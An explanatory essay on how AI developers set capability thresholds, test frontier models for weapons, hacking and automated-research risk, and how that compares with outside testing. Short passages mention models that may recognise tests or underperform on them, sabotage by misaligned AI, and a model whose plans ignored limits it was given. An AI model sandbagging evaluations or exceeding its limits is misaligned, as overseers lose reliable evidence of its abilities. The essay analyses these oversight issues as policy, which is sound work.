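# AI developers testing their own models and withholding those that fail, compared with external testing

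## What the scheme is and how it arose

AI developers test their own frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, for dangerous abilities and use the results to decide whether to release them. The best-known developers that do this are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each has published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities the company regards as dangerous, how it will test for them, and what protection it will have in place before it releases a model that has them. About a dozen companies now have one. In the main alternatives, outsiders do some of this work, either because the developer invites them or because a law requires it.

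### The four steps

The scheme has four steps. The developer first sets a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which it says stronger safeguards become necessary. It then tests whether a new model has reached that level. Next, it compares its existing safeguards, such as misuse filters or protection against theft, with those required at that threshold. Finally, it releases the model or withholds it, either from everyone outside the company or from all but selected users.

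Heron is an invented model. Its threshold comes from a worked example that Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, published with the Carnegie Endowment in 2024. The policy of Heron's developer requires stronger safeguards once a model could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The policy assumes this person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no specialist training. The model crosses the threshold if its coaching would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent.

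Nobody can test this directly without building the weapon, so Heron's developer uses substitutes. It starts with written questions in biology and chemistry, which are much easier than the real task, so a poor score would be reassuring. Heron scores well, so the developer pays for a slower study in which novices attempt harmless laboratory work that resembles the hard parts of weapons production, some with Heron's help and some with only textbooks and a search engine. Its staff also work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools, repeated tries or extra training. If they give up too early, they may record a missed danger, a result that places Heron below a threshold it has crossed. The novices with Heron do clearly better than the others, and the developer concludes that Heron is at or near the threshold.

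In Karnofsky's example, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must ensure that even a determined user will reliably fail to get weapons advice out of the released model, and that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. (Anyone who holds the weights can strip out the model's training to refuse.) Heron's developer is satisfied with its security, but testers hired to get round the model's filters succeed within days. So the company withholds Heron, rebuilds the filters, tests again and releases the model two months later. In the meantime, its engineers may go on using Heron inside the company, which is called internal deployment, unless the framework restricts that too. In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot meet the requirements should not even store the model.

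Nearly every step in this sequence requires human judgement. Researchers cannot determine from a study on harmless stand-ins whether a real attacker's odds are 8 percent or 12. Someone has to decide what result counts as crossing the threshold, how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities before trusting a low score, and how many failed attempts to get past the filters are enough. It therefore matters a good deal who makes these decisions.

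### Three powers

Any testing regime has to assign three powers: choosing the test and what counts as passing, running the test, and stopping a release. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division between developing an audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. It examines who should do each by comparing nine auditing regimes in other industries, and the answers vary. In civil aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body supervises them. Stopping a release is a separate power from judging the evidence, because an evaluator can conclude that a product fails and still have no means of keeping it off the market.

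Self-regulation gives the developer all three powers. Heron's maker wrote the threshold, designed the study, interpreted it and set the release date. Companies have been fairly open about the difficulty. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, told VentureBeat (*Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*) that when one company both releases and tests models, "there is a temptation to make the tests too easy". Anthropic responded in 2023 with an internal check, requiring its board to approve changes to the policy.

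Voluntary outside review gives some of the power to run tests, and sometimes some of the power to choose them, to an external evaluator, which is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its evidence. The developer still decides whether to stop a release and whether to give the evaluator access in the first place. Four developers agreed at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British government's institute that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Developers that do share non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) noted in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

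Two government bodies do much of this work. The UK AI Security Institute, founded as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models and tries to break their safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2025) presented it as a reformed version of the US AI Safety Institute. The agency has since renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security. The center signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, as reported in ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

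The White House has added its own voluntary scheme to test how well the most advanced American models can hack. It settled the details in August 2026, as Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. A month later it had still not released the framework to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

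When the law requires outside testing, the developer can no longer choose whether to admit the outsider. The law also determines how many of the three powers the developer loses. A statute might require an independent test but leave its design and the release decision to the company, or it might let a regulator set the test and refuse permission to release. An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. A company can commission an audit or a law can require one, but neither arrangement by itself gives the auditor a veto over release.

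### From a promise to test to a promise to withhold

Before developers had frameworks, they held models back case by case, as when OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019. The first joint promise came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments at the White House. According to the fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they agreed to internal and external security testing before release, with independent experts doing part of it. The fact sheet contains no thresholds and no requirements for what a company must do if a model tests badly.

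ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous capabilities and now operates as the nonprofit METR, had already been drafting what it called responsible scaling policies with the researcher Paul Christiano. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to state which capabilities its current protections can handle, and under what conditions it would stop deploying or scaling up models until the protections improved. It says a good policy covers limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Karnofsky later called the general form an if-then commitment, a term borrowed from an earlier paper: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y or delay the model.

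Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its explanation. The policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its current model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, defined as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. The company promised to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever it could not yet meet the safety requirements for the models it was able to build, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so.

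The policy was also meant to catch models that pass a threshold during training, between tests. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power that training a model would have taken without later improvements in technique. It would test after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months, and it aimed to design tests that triggered at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. Suppose the danger begins at 60 units, so the tests should trigger at 10. A model at 9 units would not trigger them, but its next test would come by 36 units, and would trigger before the model reached 60.

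If a model triggered a test before the required security was ready, the company would stop training while it analysed the risk. If the model proved to be close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the company decided instead that the test had been too cautious, it could write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. Amendments needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, another of Anthropic's governing bodies. Allowing the company to revise the tests was reasonable enough as engineering, since early tests were bound to be crude, but it also let the company replace a test that its own model had failed.

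OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks, and the three differed in how strictly test results determined what the company had to do. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, as Karnofsky described it for the Carnegie Endowment, the company could deploy only models whose risk scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. Google DeepMind's first version let the company decide case by case which safeguards a capability required. If a model's capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards, Google DeepMind would put the model on hold "or implement additional protocols".

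Governments then made the idea an international expectation. Britain had pressed for what it called responsible capability scaling around the Bletchley summit, and in May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, which went well beyond the White House text. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is weaker on the three powers. The companies do the assessing, and they should take account of outside evaluations and give home governments a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate".

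The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (August 2024) compared three frameworks. By the December 2025 edition, METR counted twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of these companies are among the sixteen original Seoul signatories. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine, but only eight have both. In seven, the company says it will try to elicit a model's full capabilities when it tests. Seven or eight companies thus practice the whole four-step scheme, and the rest have adopted parts of it.

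Frameworks have also changed after publication. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, which Karnofsky led, dropped the promise to pause, and by May the policy had reached version 3.3. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

### Why developers went first

The case for letting developers lead on testing was good in 2023, and parts of it still hold. Some tests have to happen in the middle of training, when only the developer has a copy of the model, and sharing copies creates the risk of theft that the safeguards are supposed to prevent. Testing also depends on elicitation, which means getting strong performance out of a model. This takes researchers with long experience, most of whom work for the companies that build the models.

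METR stressed speed. A company can adopt a policy in months, find out what does not work and revise it. Whoever writes the rules can then draw on the resulting procedures and the staff who have run them. An if-then commitment also had the political advantage of being acceptable both to people who thought catastrophic capabilities were close and to people who thought them remote, because it imposed heavy burdens only if those capabilities appeared.

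No regulator was ready to do the job. As late as September 2024, Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular if-then commitments. Stein and colleagues suggest, as a rough first estimate, that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of employees for auditing. Even Brundage and colleagues, who argue for much stronger outside scrutiny, propose private auditors partly so that safety does not depend entirely on governments having the expertise and agility.

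These reasons do not support all three powers equally. Possession and skill are reasons for the developer to run the tests, or at least help run them. Speed is a reason to let it write the first drafts. None of these reasons does much to show that the developer alone should decide whether a release goes ahead, the decision in which it has the most money at stake. The main argument for giving it that power was that nobody else was in a position to decide.

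METR, one of the scheme's designers, called responsible scaling policies a first step and said it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Karnofsky, another of the designers, wrote that developers should ultimately face stricter rules than they would set for themselves. He sketched a sequence of voluntary policies, then formal standards and outside audits, then regulation built on whatever had proved workable. He could imagine this happening within about two years, or by about September 2026.

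## Setting the capability thresholds

Developers set most capability thresholds by first describing how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. METR calls these descriptions threat models and found three that recur across the companies' frameworks: someone uses a model to build a biological weapon, someone uses a model to attack computer systems, and AI automates AI research, which makes every other dangerous capability arrive sooner. The developer then works out what a model would have to be able to do for the scenario to happen. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets its thresholds at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. Developers also have to choose a measurable proxy for those capabilities and decide what score on it counts as crossing the threshold. They need a safety margin as well, because models improve between tests.

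### From story to pass mark

Heron's threshold was a 10 percent chance that a novice it had coached would succeed. Its developer has to make assumptions to turn that into a pass mark. Heron and the figures here are invented.

Suppose the developer divides the attack into five stages, and the novice has to complete all of them. With textbooks and a search engine, he has a 40 percent chance of completing each stage, so his overall chance is 0.4⁵, or about 1 percent. For the overall chance to reach 10 percent, his chance at each stage would have to rise to about 63 percent. The developer picks a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty for each stage. If novices working with Heron complete more than 63 percent of these tasks, Heron has crossed the threshold.

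The developer would be unwise to wait for 63 percent, because Heron may improve before the next test and its users may get better performance from it than the testers did. So the developer sets an alarm at 55 percent, which corresponds to an overall chance of about 5 percent.

This pass mark is quite sensitive to the assumptions behind it. If the attack has four hard stages instead of five, the mark falls to 56 percent, so a model that scores 60 percent passes under the five-stage assumption but fails under the four-stage one. The multiplication also assumes that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next. If the same novices tend to do well throughout, the real chance of completing every stage is higher at any given average score, and a mark of 63 percent is too lenient. The 10 percent figure is a choice about how much risk to accept, and experiments can't determine what it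 should be.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind give no such number in their biological thresholds, which use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young, whereas xAI and the AI company Magic rely more on quantitative benchmarks, according to METR. Vague wording honestly reflects how much rests on guesses like the ones above, but it also allows a developer to decide which results count as crossing the threshold after it has seen them.

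### Safety margins

Anthropic's first policy set an explicit sixfold margin in effective compute. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company judged the risk minimal because capabilities were still rising fairly smoothly with scale. At the same time, it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it said rushed testing produced worse elicitation. That is a fair reason, but a longer interval needs a larger margin, and Anthropic had said it could not measure its existing margin.

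A developer can also build the margin into the thresholds by adding one that a model would reach before the one the developer fears most. OpenAI has a "High" and a "Critical" level for each danger it tracks. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories should define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model has passed every tier must therefore define a new one.

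### The three companies compared

Anthropic's current thresholds took effect on 8 July 2026. The OpenAI thresholds in the table come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, and the Google DeepMind thresholds come from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Both versions date from 2025.

| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
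| Biology, known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating known threats | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Biology, new weapons | A functional substitute for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can carry out the whole process of making one | No separate level |
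| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: as good as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated, self-improving research | AI use has sped up progress well beyond historical rates, or a model can replace any AI research team at Google at similar cost |

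The biological thresholds look similar but use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. The choice of baseline matters because if a developer compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, each would add only a little. Models could then become dangerous through many small improvements without any one of them crossing a threshold.

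The developers' thresholds differ more in their consequences than in their wording. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires security controls during development. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google DeepMind reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before it launches a model that has reached one of its levels. For the AI research levels, it also reviews a safety case before large-scale internal deployment.

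Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. At the first biological threshold, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it already has, including filters on weapons questions, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft. At the threshold for new weapons, it plans to extend protections of that strength to more kinds of use and to brief policymakers on the most likely routes to an attack. It recommends that the industry meet a much more demanding standard at that threshold, with safeguards that even a well-resourced group would be unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic writes of its industry recommendations as a whole that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

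Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) has two thresholds for weapons, one for sabotage by misaligned AI and one for automated research, and version 3.4 covers the same subjects. Neither version has a threshold for cyberattacks, which is odd because METR listed cyber operations among the threats that version 2.2 covered. Anthropic can still withhold a model that is dangerously good at hacking, but none of these thresholds would require it to.

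### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The threshold for automated AI research addresses the risk that, if AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, capabilities could rise so quickly that all the other dangers arrive before the safeguards do. This risk doesn't require anyone to carry out an attack. A company can observe its own research directly instead of testing a harmless imitation, but this has made the threshold no easier to apply.

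In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to describe the most immediate risks from a model with its own goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

That line soon became hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

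Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the comparison to an entry-level researcher. A model would now cross the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In its first risk report under this policy, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR examined the report and wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

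Readers also found the new wording ambiguous. "Twice the progress" could mean that AI capabilities improve twice as fast, or that researchers get twice as much done. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the first. In its example, computing power for training grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together make a ninefold gain. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

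Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the substance, but the two readings differ greatly. In the example, if computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026) added in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so discovery speeds up less than their work does. If labour and experiments matter equally, and experiments do not increase, then discovering improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Because the easy ideas would also run out sooner, Cotra estimated roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, a company could double its researchers' productivity and still be a long way from the threshold.

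In this example, a model that improves ninefold per year improves threefold in six months, well within a sixfold safety margin. If the rate accelerated to 81-fold per year, the model would improve ninefold in six months and could pass both the alarm and the danger point between one test and the next.

Anthropic changed the threshold again in version 3.4. The rate of progress now has to be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it had seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. It also has to seem likely that continuing the trend would lead to still greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could lead" to this. Both changes make the threshold harder to meet.

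### Crossing it

The next risk report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

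METR had access to the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figure behind the dispute, an acceleration of 1.97, which METR calculated from the private report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

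METR objected that the public version understated the acceleration, but it did not catch Anthropic concealing a clear crossing. Describing 1.97 as "less than 2" is correct but misleading, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 that autumn once it included more of Anthropic's unreleased models. When the choice of models changes the estimate that much, the number alone cannot settle whether a threshold of exactly 2 has been crossed, and someone has to decide.

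Anthropic's own assessment changed within days. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in an amended prospectus on 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 6 November, Cotra argued that the company had already crossed the threshold. She relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate investigation inside the company. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that study.

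On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a second amendment to the prospectus that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

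The two statements are compatible. The system card is about one model, while the threshold covers the pace of progress across models, and the policy lets the company count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. Counting expected doublings is sensible because it adds a safety margin of time. As Zinner points out, by the time benchmark results show an acceleration, the research that caused it is already over. However, outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted the forecasts that METR had been shown, which kept METR from publishing them.

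In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, so meeting the threshold does not oblige it to stop anything. Under its policy, the company instead plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for trouble, systematically assess how its models behave, and publish risk reports reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. In the November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

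### Whether a movable line binds

A sceptic could conclude from this history that the thresholds do not bind Anthropic at all. The company dropped the entry-level researcher threshold two weeks after admitting that it was struggling to rule out that a model had reached it. It resolved the ambiguity of version 3.0 in favour of the more demanding reading, and raised the threshold again in July, when its own estimates were close to 2. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of its staff, concedes that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to it.

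The change to Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is better evidence for the sceptic. Until May 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable threat actors make such weapons. Now it has to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, by Anthropic's own account, its models may significantly help the relevant actors but do not meet the new threshold. The revision also broadened the threshold to cover weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old one applied only to weapons that could do far more damage than that. It is therefore unclear whether the models would have crossed the old threshold, but Anthropic did make the requirement about help harder to meet, and its models may well have met the old version.

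Anthropic's defence is that the early thresholds were badly defined, and for the most part they were. A model could meet the old threshold by doing everything a junior researcher does, yet barely change the pace of AI progress if the bottleneck is computing power or the judgement of senior staff. The wording of version 3.0 also had two meanings. Anthropic said it revised the biological threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", which is what a threshold is for. It logged that revision publicly, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on both of the updated thresholds. A company that only wanted to avoid its own thresholds would also be unlikely to have told investors in November that it had met the hardest version of one.

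Anthropic's original policy required a pause if a model reached a capability level without the required safeguards. By the time of that announcement in November, the consequence was a list of projects, some of which were already under way. The announcement therefore shows that Anthropic will admit to crossing a threshold when the consequences are modest, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if they were severe.

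The objection and the defence are both largely right, because they concern different questions. Most of the corrections made sense. But Anthropic made them itself, often when its models were already near the old threshold, and outsiders have no good way to tell a better threshold from a more convenient one. Anthropic could make this much easier to judge, with little extra work, by reporting for a year or so after each change whether its models have crossed the old threshold.

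## Running the tests in-house

Once a developer has set a threshold, it has to find out whether a new model crosses it, and it gathers most of that evidence itself. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 this way, released it on 1 September 2026, and published the results in a system card, a document that gives a developer's test results for one model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company ran most of the tests in-house and brought in outsiders for some. Vetted users get Mythos 5.1, and everyone else gets the same model with stricter filters, under the name Claude Fable 5.1.

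### Choosing the tasks

A test campaign begins with tasks that stand in for the danger. The easiest to run are question sets. Anthropic uses one from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety called the Virology Capabilities Test, which is multiple-choice and includes images. Experts average 0.221 on it, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. A score that far above the experts' shows that the model has a lot of the relevant knowledge, but the test is not much use for ranking strong models. When Anthropic updated its version to suit newer models, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, although neither model had changed.

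Agent tasks are closer to real work because the model gets tools and a goal and works alone through many steps. ExploitBench, a hacking test, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and tries to build a working attack. A program checks how many of 16 steps the model completes, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 five tries at each flaw, with up to 300 turns per try, and it completed 11.8 steps on average. Counting steps shows a model's progress before it can complete a whole attack, which a pass-or-fail score would miss.

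The slowest tests are trials with people, often called uplift trials, which measure how much better people do with the model than without it. Anthropic included two in its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic biology scenarios. For Mythos 5.1, it held a tabletop exercise to test whether the model could let ordinary biologists do the work of specialists. Five teams of PhD-level biologists and people skilled in using language models had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists.

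The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Generalists with Mythos 5.1 nearly kept up with specialists who also had it, though the exercise covered only five teams and one problem. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise could not test this because every team had it. To measure how much the model helped, Anthropic would have needed a group without it, like the one in the Heron study.

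### Getting the model to try

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a test of the finished product might measure only its refusals, which someone who stole the model or a clever user could get past. Developers therefore prepare a "helpful-only" version that is not trained to refuse. Anthropic used an early helpful-only version for its work with experts and for several of the scores on known biological weapons. It ran the automated tests for new weapons on the final model. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or did poorly on a small share of the biology tasks, but Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions much.

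The testers then work on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. In one test, the model studies a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences that should score highly. Mythos 5.1 had eight attempts, each with two hours of computing time and a million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. In a second round, Anthropic gave it 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports by an older model to learn from, and its results improved on every measure. ExploitBench has a second version, in which the software prompts a model that stops early to keep trying.

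A model's test score can depend heavily on how much effort the tester puts in. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated network attack with 32 steps, and the blog post *How good is Mythos?* notes that scores on it vary considerably with the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 28 steps in the best of ten attempts. A tester who ran the simulation only once would probably have reported a lower number.

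### Scoring and judgement

Each test needs a score that counts as notable. Anthropic set it at 0.80 for two long virology tasks, in which a model plans the whole process of obtaining a pathogen, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. In another test, the model designs DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus but slip past the companies that screen DNA orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and it would have had to do so for all ten to reach even Anthropic's lower level of concern. Anthropic puts little trust in this apparently reassuring result, because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept others that would not. The company plans to drop the test.

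Experts assess what automatic scoring misses. Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. This gap could come from the scenario or the chemist's skill with the model as easily as from the model. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

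Finally, the company writes its conclusion. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed its threshold for known weapons, so it treated the model as if it had. It concluded that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, although the model had exceeded notable marks on both automated tests for that threshold. In the RNA test, it scored above the 75th percentile of 57 people from the top of the American job market in the field. In the other test, which involves predicting whether modified virus shells will assemble properly, it did better than a specialised protein model.

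Anthropic relied instead on reports from the experts, who found that the model rarely had original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented the findings of earlier studies and made plans that ignored the limits it had been given. The company calls the automated tests "necessary but insufficient" indicators, so a high score does not show that a model has crossed the threshold. This reasoning is sound, but it makes the tests one-sided evidence, because a low score would have supported release, while Anthropic soon discounted a high score as a reason against it.

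The experts' evidence is also limited because most of them had used the early helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspected had more pronounced weaknesses than the final model. The company saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but said the difference between the versions modestly reduced its confidence. It gave Mythos 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5 had, although it did not think the model had crossed the threshold. In June, Anthropic had already found that judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models.

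### Why a low score is weak evidence

A model that does something in a test is capable of it, but a failure may be due to the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as tests being able to establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. In an older example it cites, GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded 5 percent of the time on a test of exploiting a common type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it succeeded 71 percent of the time on a single try and every time with repeated tries.

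*Declare and Justify* (2024), by the same two authors, lists assumptions that must hold for a low score to be reassuring. The testers must have thought of all the relevant ways to do harm and drawn out the model's full ability. Success at the stand-in task must also be necessary for success at the real one, because otherwise a model could fail the test and still do the real task another way. Anthropic's DNA test violates this last assumption if its grader rejects designs that would work.

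Even with a perfect task and perfect elicitation, chance remains. Suppose a model fails 30 times out of 30. Its true success rate per try, p, could still be well above zero. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which 30 failures in a row would happen 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5 percent.

An attacker may also try far more often than the tester did. If the model succeeds on 5 percent of tries, a tester who makes 30 tries has a 21 percent chance of seeing no successes (0.95³⁰). An attacker who makes 100 independent tries has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The table combines the two calculations. Its last column assumes the true success rate is the highest that the test result doesn't rule out.

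| Tries in the test, all failures | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

These figures overstate the danger in some cases. Tries are often not independent, because a model that lacks crucial knowledge will fail for the same reason every time. The attacker also has to recognise a success. A hacker can run each attack and see at once whether it works, so a hundred tries may take little time, but someone trying to grow a virus might need weeks to check each attempt. Repeated tries therefore matter much more for cyberattacks than for biology, but cyberattacks are also easier to test a thousand times.

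Models may also recognise a test or underperform on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic says little about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

### The loss of an upper limit

Testers have long worked around the missing upper bound by using tasks much easier than the dangerous one, like Heron's written questions. This works only while the best models still fail the easier tasks, and by 2026 testers were running out of tasks that those models failed.

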